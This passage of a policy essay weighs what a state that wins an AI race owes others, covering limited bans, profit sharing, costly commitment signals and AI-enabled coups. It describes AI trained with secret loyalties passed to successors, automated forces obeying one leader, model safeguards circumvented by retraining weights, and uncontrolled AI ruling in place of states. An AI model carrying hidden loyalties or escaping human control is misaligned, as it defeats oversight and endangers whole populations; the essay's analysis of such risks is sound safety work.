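Under the defensive argument, the winner may therefore stop an attack that a rival is visibly preparing. It may not carry out a general disarmament of other countries without their consent, unless it is about to lose the ability to do so and the danger is very great. Even then, it would have to disarm itself as well and protect the countries it had made vulnerable.

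### Forbidding others to build comparable AI

Bass allows victors to impose arms control, and a winner might use this to justify a ban on rival AI. But a ban on general-purpose AI would also deprive rivals of a tool for medicine and industry. Bass condemns the Morgenthau Plan, an American wartime proposal to break Germany up into farming regions so that it could not fight again. The Allies made a smaller mistake of the same kind in November 1945, when American troops in Japan destroyed five cyclotrons, which were used for nuclear physics research, and dumped the pieces at sea. American scientists protested, and the War Department admitted its error.

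West Germany's later position is a better model. In 1954 it promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and went on to build nuclear power stations. A comparable rule would forbid only AI's most dangerous abilities, such as planning a disarming strike or improving itself without human control. The winner would have to let other countries use safe systems for everything else. If the reason for the ban is that anyone might lose control of superintelligence, the ban must cover the winner's own laboratories too.

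A temporary ban can make the winner's lead much harder to overcome. If the winner starts one year ahead and keeps working while everyone else stops for five years, its rivals will resume six years behind. To avoid this, the winner would have to stop as well or share what it learned.

France accepted an outside limit on its power in 1860, when Napoleon III sent troops to Ottoman Syria after massacres of Christians there. Suspicious European governments made him declare that the force would seek no territory, exclusive influence or special trading rights. The troops were supposed to leave by the end of February 1861. When France wanted them to stay longer, it had to call an international conference, and it got three more months. France had rivals strong enough to insist on a deadline, but the winner of an AI race would not.

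Supervision was less effective in the Marshall Islands. The United States governed them from 1947 as a trustee for the United Nations, but the Security Council had the final say over the arrangement, and the United States has a veto there. In 1954 the islanders asked the United Nations to stop American nuclear tests in the islands, but the tests continued until 1958.

A ban on AI should therefore lapse after a short term, perhaps two years, unless a body in which the other countries hold real votes renews it. The winner should have no veto over renewal. Experts without ties to the winner should judge whether the technical danger remains.

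### When the danger has passed

An emergency permission lasts only as long as the danger that justified it. For Walzer, Britain's permission to bomb cities ended in 1942. A state that waived safety tests, kept evidence from legislators or sabotaged foreign laboratories because a rival might win likewise loses that excuse when it wins. The safety-test waivers should end first, because no rival is close behind any more and the winner's system is the most powerful, and perhaps the least understood, that anyone has built.

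Officials often find new uses for old powers, as Arthur Harris did for the bombing of Germany after 1942. A victorious government might say it needs wartime secrecy or surveillance against terrorists, and it could be right, since engineered diseases would still be a threat. But it would need to make a separate case for using those powers against the new danger, and that case would need its own review. For example, export controls meant to stop China from winning would have to end, though a narrower rule against selling chips to people who design pathogens might replace them. Governments could make this easier by recording, when they adopt each measure, the danger it is meant to address.

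Some duties continue after the emergency. Walzer holds that an occupier must offer refuge to people who cooperated with it and are in danger when it leaves, as France owed refuge to the Algerians who had fought in its army. A state that recruited informants in foreign AI laboratories would owe them the same protection.

### Sharing gains and decisions

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed the common good principle, which holds that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, working with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested a more specific version for companies, the windfall clause. A company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy.

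World output is about $120 trillion a year. Suppose a company promised a fifth of any profits above 1 per cent of that. If its profits reached 5 per cent, or $6 trillion, it would owe $960 billion, about $120 for each person alive. Lazar argues that after a war, resources should go to the neediest people rather than those with the strongest grievances. If the money went only to the roughly 800 million people living below the poverty line of $3 a day, each would get about $1,200 a year, which is more than the poverty line itself.

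Newer proposals would share more than cash. In 2024 Altman suggested that everyone might receive a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away. In 2025 Bostrom proposed "open global investment", under which companies building AGI would sell shares to people and governments around the world. Bostrom's proposal would spread ownership more widely, but mostly to those who already had money to invest.

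The winner's companies and taxpayers paid for the technology, so they can fairly claim their costs and a normal profit. But if the winner forbids other countries to build comparable AI, part of its income comes from the ban, and it owes those countries some of what they could have earned without the ban. Bass criticises George W. Bush for reserving contracts in Iraq for countries that had risked soldiers' lives there, because this would turn what Bush called a just war into a source of profit. A winner that claimed to be racing in self-defence would invite the same criticism if it kept the gains from AI for itself and its allies.

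Even if the winner paid other countries generously, they would still depend on its goodwill. They should therefore share in decisions that affect their survival and independence, such as whether the winner uses its power to disarm others, how far a ban extends, and when to release a more powerful system. They have no comparable claim to vote on how the winner runs its schools or hospitals.

### Would letting go restart the race?

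The best argument for keeping dominance is that giving it up would bring back the original danger. If the winner lifted its ban or shared its models, several states might race again, this time all knowing that superintelligence was possible and how valuable it was. One of them might be crueller or more careless than the winner. A government that had taken great risks to prevent such an outcome would seem foolish to permit it a year later.

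Thomas Jefferson made an argument of this kind about slavery in 1820. He compared it to holding a wolf by the ear: "we can neither hold him, nor safely let him go". He owned slaves himself, and the fear of what they might do if freed became a reason to keep them enslaved. The fear of a new AI race may be much better founded. But anyone who dominates others can expect them to want power of their own, so the dominant side can always make this argument, including a victorious China.

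The argument also goes further than the original justification supports. The racing state said it had to prevent a rival from dominating everyone. An arrangement in which nobody dominates would also prevent that, so a winner may keep its power only while it has no safe way to reach such an arrangement.

How long that takes depends on the risks of waiting as well as the risks of giving up dominance. Suppose that giving it up immediately carries a 10 per cent chance of a disastrous new race, and that each year spent building joint controls removes a fifth of the remaining chance. Suppose too that each year of unchecked power adds a 1 per cent chance of an equally bad tyranny. Simply adding these invented risks gives the following totals.

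| Years before release | Risk of a disastrous race | Risk of tyranny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 2% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 4% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 10% | 11.1% |

The best time for the state to give up its dominance is after about four years, and waiting ten years is worse than giving it up at once. If the yearly risk of tyranny were only 0.1 per cent, the best time would be after about 14 years. If it were 2 per cent or more, the state would gain nothing by waiting. A winner that trusts itself will choose a low estimate of this risk, which is a good reason to let others estimate it.

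These figures cover only the chance that the winner abuses its power, not the wrong of subjecting other countries to that power in the meantime. That wrong is another reason to give up that power sooner. The figures also depend on the winner using the delay to build joint controls. If it does not, the risk of a new race stays at 10 per cent, and each year of waiting only adds to the risk of tyranny.

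## Whether a dominant state can bind itself

Nobody could force a state with a decisive strategic advantage to share its gains, let a ban lapse or give up its dominance on time. It would have to restrain itself, and other countries would have to believe in advance that it would. This is the commitment problem behind many preventive wars, from the rising state's side. Political scientists have mostly studied how strong states deal with it after wars.

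### Why winners sometimes tie their own hands

In *After Victory* (2001), the American political scientist John Ikenberry compares victory in a major war to a windfall. With its new power, the winner can dominate other states, abandon them, or set up institutions that make its favourable position last. He argues that leading states turned to institutions cautiously in 1815, more ambitiously in 1919 and most thoroughly in 1945. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led in creating the United Nations, the Bretton Woods bodies for international money and lending, NATO and a security treaty with Japan.

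Ikenberry explains this self-restraint as a bargain. The winner accepts limits on its power and gives up some immediate gains. In return, weaker states commit themselves to an order that suits the winner and may outlast its strength. The weaker states get some assurance that the winner will neither dominate nor abandon them. Ikenberry thinks international institutions can limit what a winner gains, much as a stable democracy makes losing an election bearable by preventing the winners from using one victory to rule forever.

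He thinks democracies are better at binding themselves, because outsiders can see how they make decisions and can try to influence them. In 1815 a proposed security guarantee among the great powers failed mainly because the autocracies involved could not bind themselves. The eccentric personal diplomacy of Russia's Tsar Alexander was the most visible sign of this. A supporter of racing can therefore argue that, if somebody has to win, an American promise of restraint may be more credible than a Chinese one.

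The main criticism of the 1945 example is that the United States had a rival. Realists, who explain world politics mostly by the distribution of power, hold that fear of the Soviet Union kept the Western allies together. Ikenberry concedes that the Cold War makes it hard to tell how much the institutions achieved on their own. He points instead to the 1990s. Many realists expected NATO to decay and Germany and Japan to become strategic rivals of the United States, but neither happened.

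That shows the order could survive without a Soviet threat, but not that it restrained Washington. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book but doubted that such institutions effectively limit a dominant state's power. Two American decisions give him some support. In August 1971, without consulting the allies, President Nixon stopped honoring the main U.S. obligation under Bretton Woods, which was to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval.

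A state that won an AI race would also have less reason to make Ikenberry's bargain. In 1945 the United States needed its allies' bases, soldiers and markets, and could expect its lead to shrink as Europe recovered. If machines supplied a state's labour and weapons and its lead kept growing, it would need little from anyone and would have no decline to prepare for. At the extreme, weak states would have nothing to offer it, which limits Ikenberry's claim that inequality makes the bargain easier because the leader can more easily make concessions and the weak want protection.

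### What a promise has to cost

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning destroy them as independent countries, even if AI made this easy. They are not sure that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, but they think a rival's fear of one could be enough to start a war. They argue that restraint is in America's own interest because China would have less reason to attack first if it trusted the promise.

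A promise alone proves little, because an aggressive government would make the same one. Patell and Guest therefore turn to costly signals, actions whose burden on a state either reveals something about its intentions or changes what it would gain by breaking its word. They distinguish four kinds.

| Signal | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise save it the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
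| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public pledge that would disgrace a president who broke it |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Money spent on making AI respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Paying for the same research every year |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, the state gets it back | A deposit that a third party holds |

Suppose the United States would lose 10 in trust and trade by breaking a promise. A government that would gain 5 by exploiting other countries would keep its word, but one that would gain 500 would break it and still be 490 better off. Sunk and instalment costs, which the government bears whether or not it keeps its promise, deter even less. Breaking the promise would still bring the whole of the extra gain, so these costs would not stop even the government that would gain only 5.

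Such payments also don't show which kind of government is making them. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 50. A peaceful government would pay up to 50 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 550, because it would avoid the war and later gain 500 by breaking its promise. An aggressive government can therefore match any payment a peaceful one would make. A penalty for breaking the promise works better than a payment if it is at least as large as the gain. The penalty usually doesn't show whether the government is peaceful either, but it gives even an aggressive government a reason to keep its promise.

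Patell and Guest call the main difficulty the power shift problem. The penalties for breaking a promise may look heavy today but trivial beside what a state could gain with a decisive advantage. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to China and made them richer. Foreign governments might want to punish the United States but have no way to do it. A dominant state would still have some reason to keep its word, since it may prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but Patell and Guest doubt that this reason would be enough.

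The type shift problem is that intentions can change, either because new leaders take office or because power changes the old ones. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival refrains from attacking only if

p ≤ c/V,

where p is the chance that a peaceful United States later turns aggressive, c is what a preventive war would cost the rival, and V is the harm of being trampled. If being trampled is ten times as bad as the war, the rival tolerates a risk of 10 per cent. Suppose each presidential term carries a 5 per cent chance of an aggressive turn. Over three terms the risk is about 14 per cent, so even a completely sincere president could not offer enough reassurance. If the war would be nuclear, and being trampled only one and a half times as bad, the rival would tolerate a risk of up to 67 per cent. A doubtful promise may therefore be enough while attacking the United States remains ruinous.

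Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure what AI can do. Suppose China sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would use it to trample China. China's overall risk of being trampled is then 12 per cent. To bring this down to 10 per cent, American promises need only lower the last figure from 40 to 33 per cent, and they might need to last only until China caught up. If China were certain about the first two steps, the promises would have to lower the last figure to 10 per cent. American officials who declare that whoever wins AI wins everything therefore make their own country's promises harder to believe.

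### Taking the option away

A more ambitious approach is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action after which the United States could not trample anyone even if it wanted to. It would solve both problems, because neither the size of the temptation nor the character of the president would matter. Some of the measures they discuss would need only new rules, but others depend on technology that nobody has built.

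AI companies already write model specifications, which set out how a developer wants its systems to behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding a requirement to respect other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already pledged to do in the UN Charter. Making models obey this rule would be hard, because users still find ways around developers' prohibitions, and anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing prohibited requests. China would also have to be sure that there was no secret American model without the rule.

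Even an obedient model might invent a sensor that made a disarming strike possible, or help build a successor that lacked the rule. Developers could try to make each generation of AI pass the rule on unchanged, but they might then be unable to correct a mistake in it. Special hardware might keep AI from having the most threatening abilities, though its designers think it could take several years to develop.

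Institutional checks need no new technology. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. It could also narrow the exceptions that let a president hide covert action from most of its members, and stop the defence secretary from restricting reports on secret AI weapons to a handful of legislators. Such laws are hard to pass and to word. Congress did not enact the war powers bills of 2014, 2021 and 2023 that Patell and Guest cite. The 2014 bill covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to a first strike by machines, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours. A later Congress could also repeal even a well-written law.

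In an escrow, a third party holds something valuable until its owner has kept a promise. In the earlier example, the deposit would have to be worth at least 500. AI could quickly make any fixed sum too small by speeding up economic growth. A deposit of $1 trillion is about 3 per cent of the yearly output of a $30 trillion economy, but only 0.3 per cent if that economy grows tenfold. A fixed repayment date would let the owner wait, collect the money and attack.

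Patell and Guest therefore suggest keeping many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American users could work with the chips remotely and indefinitely, but the host could destroy the chips if the United States broke its commitment. The host would have to act before American forces seized them, and it would need the courage to punish a state that had just shown it could crush another country.

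Active shields, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, are weapons that can fire only after someone has attacked their owner. The United States would build its arsenal this way so that rivals could see it was unable to strike first. The closest existing device is the lock on a nuclear weapon, which stops a rogue officer but not a president. A shield would have to determine automatically whether an attack had happened. Its owner would have reason to unlock it with false evidence of an attack, and an enemy would have reason to keep it locked during a real one. Shields would also have to make up most of the arsenal, or the United States could strike with the rest.

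A geographical limit would be simpler, because a missile can detect its location more easily than it can detect who started a war. The missile could disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. But the country could not use such a missile to retaliate against that rival either, so limiting all its missiles this way would mean giving up nuclear deterrence.

Automatic degradation would punish the United States without anyone deciding to. For example, a switch could cut power to important military data centres when sensors detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest compare this with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. When Britain, France and Germany triggered that process in 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise the result, so even an automatic penalty depended on governments being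 willing to apply it. A physical switch would avoid this weakness, but a rival that faked the signal could switch off American defences at the start of a war.

| Measure | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty in model specifications | Specifications, and training that makes models mostly follow them | Reliable obedience, and a way to prove it to a rival |
| Institutional checks | Congressional oversight and war powers law | The stricter rules, which need political support |
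| Escrow | Ordinary escrow and remote use of chips | A host that both sides trust, and a large enough deposit |
| Active shields | Locks against unauthorised use | Weapons that can tell reliably whether their owner is under attack |
| Automatic degradation | Sanctions that return by default | Sensors and switches that neither side can fool |

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept the last three measures today, and they are not sure it should. More advanced AI might make binding promises easier. Rendall and colleagues point out that this would help coercion as well as cooperation, since a machine that could be relied on to keep promises could also be relied on to carry out threats.

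Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen also argue for "restraint" in *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments abroad, more investment at home and less economic coercion. They argue that China's pursuit of AI dominance is "not an existential threat", because the nuclear deterrent keeps the United States secure. Restraint needs no new inventions, and after some years it might make the United States look less dangerous. But it binds nobody, since the next president could reverse it. It also assumes that nuclear deterrence still works, whereas Patell and Guest ask what could reassure a rival if it no longer did.

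Lonergan and Jensen hope that AI will let the United States replace many of its troops with drones and cut its defence budget. But soldiers sometimes refuse orders, so replacing them could remove one of the limits on what a president can do.

### Who would be keeping the promise?

A promise by the United States is in practice a promise by the people who govern it, and AI could greatly reduce how many of them matter. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and if a government abuses them or their families badly enough, they can overthrow it or let others do so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that automation could weaken both checks.

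*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) makes a similar point about plotters, who have traditionally needed many accomplices but might need only a few with very advanced AI. Suppose an illegal seizure of power requires 100 officers to cooperate, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is about 0.6 per cent. If automation reduces the 100 officers to five, the chance rises to 77 per cent. Real officers watch one another, so their choices are not independent, but a smaller plot still has fewer people whose refusal could stop it.

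Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three dangers. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its AI, which each generation would pass on to the next. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and designing weapons. Plotters would not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other units from intervening.

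All of this depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when Davidson and his colleagues wrote, and the first two dangers also depend on governments and armies using it. Davidson and his colleagues expect military competition to push armies to adopt such systems, and a crisis to shorten the testing. A race therefore makes both a coup and an accident more likely. The congressional commission's Manhattan Project proposal might put all advanced AI work into one national project, which would also leave fewer rivals able to detect or resist a plot. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks.

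Power could also become concentrated without a coup. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect AI to strengthen the American presidency against Congress and the courts unless new laws prevent it. Officials may resist an unlawful order because they object to it or fear prosecution later, but AI systems would by default have neither reason. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people spoke up, whereas developers will build government AI to keep secrets. AI could also act too fast for a judge to intervene. Qureshi reports Hadshar's view that a small elite with very powerful AI might evade the old checks on power while elections continued as usual.

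AI could also strengthen those checks. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government systems could comply automatically with court orders or report abuses directly to Congress. But a president would have to accept such systems, or Congress would have to insist on them.

American checks have recently weakened for reasons that have little to do with AI. The *Democracy Report 2026* from the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research organisation that rates political systems, no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, the first such downgrade in more than 50 years. Pew Research Center reports that V-Dem rated the country 0.57 for 2025 on a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest since 1965, and that its measures of legislative and judicial limits on the president were the lowest in over a century. The election scores in that rating still describe 2024, as V-Dem explains in its *Release statement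 for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset*, so the fall mostly reflects changes in the limits on the executive, the rule of law and freedom of expression.

Such ratings involve judgement, and a later government could reverse the decline. But a foreign government deciding whether to trust an American promise has to consider how much could change within a few years. In Ikenberry's account, the openness of the American system helped reassure other countries in 1945.

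Davidson and colleagues warn that a coup in the country with the best AI could give its leaders control of the rest of the world. Every promise the country had made abroad would then depend on people who had just overthrown their own constitution. Foreigners could also seize this power if much of the army was automated. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that a cyberattack could disable such an army or give the attacker command of it. If nobody controlled the AI, as Rendall and colleagues fear, it might rule in place of any state, and no human promise would restrain it.

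Many of the safeguards against a coup would also make promises to other countries more believable. Forethought wants developers to let outsiders check their AI for secret loyalties and to train it to refuse to help with a coup. It also wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers, and it wants no single person to command enough military AI to seize power. A president who needed other people's help to use the armed forces against Congress would probably also need help to use them against China.

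Rivals could demand some of these safeguards from each other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that the best arms control might be for each country to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their forces. Bessent says Trump and Xi accepted a rule on human involvement in November, but that rule would not be enough. One person could satisfy it, and if that person were the president, it would restrain nobody. A useful agreement would require many people to take part, with the time and legal protection to refuse. Forces organised that way would probably be slower than fully automated ones, so neither country is likely to accept the requirement unless it can check that the other has complied.
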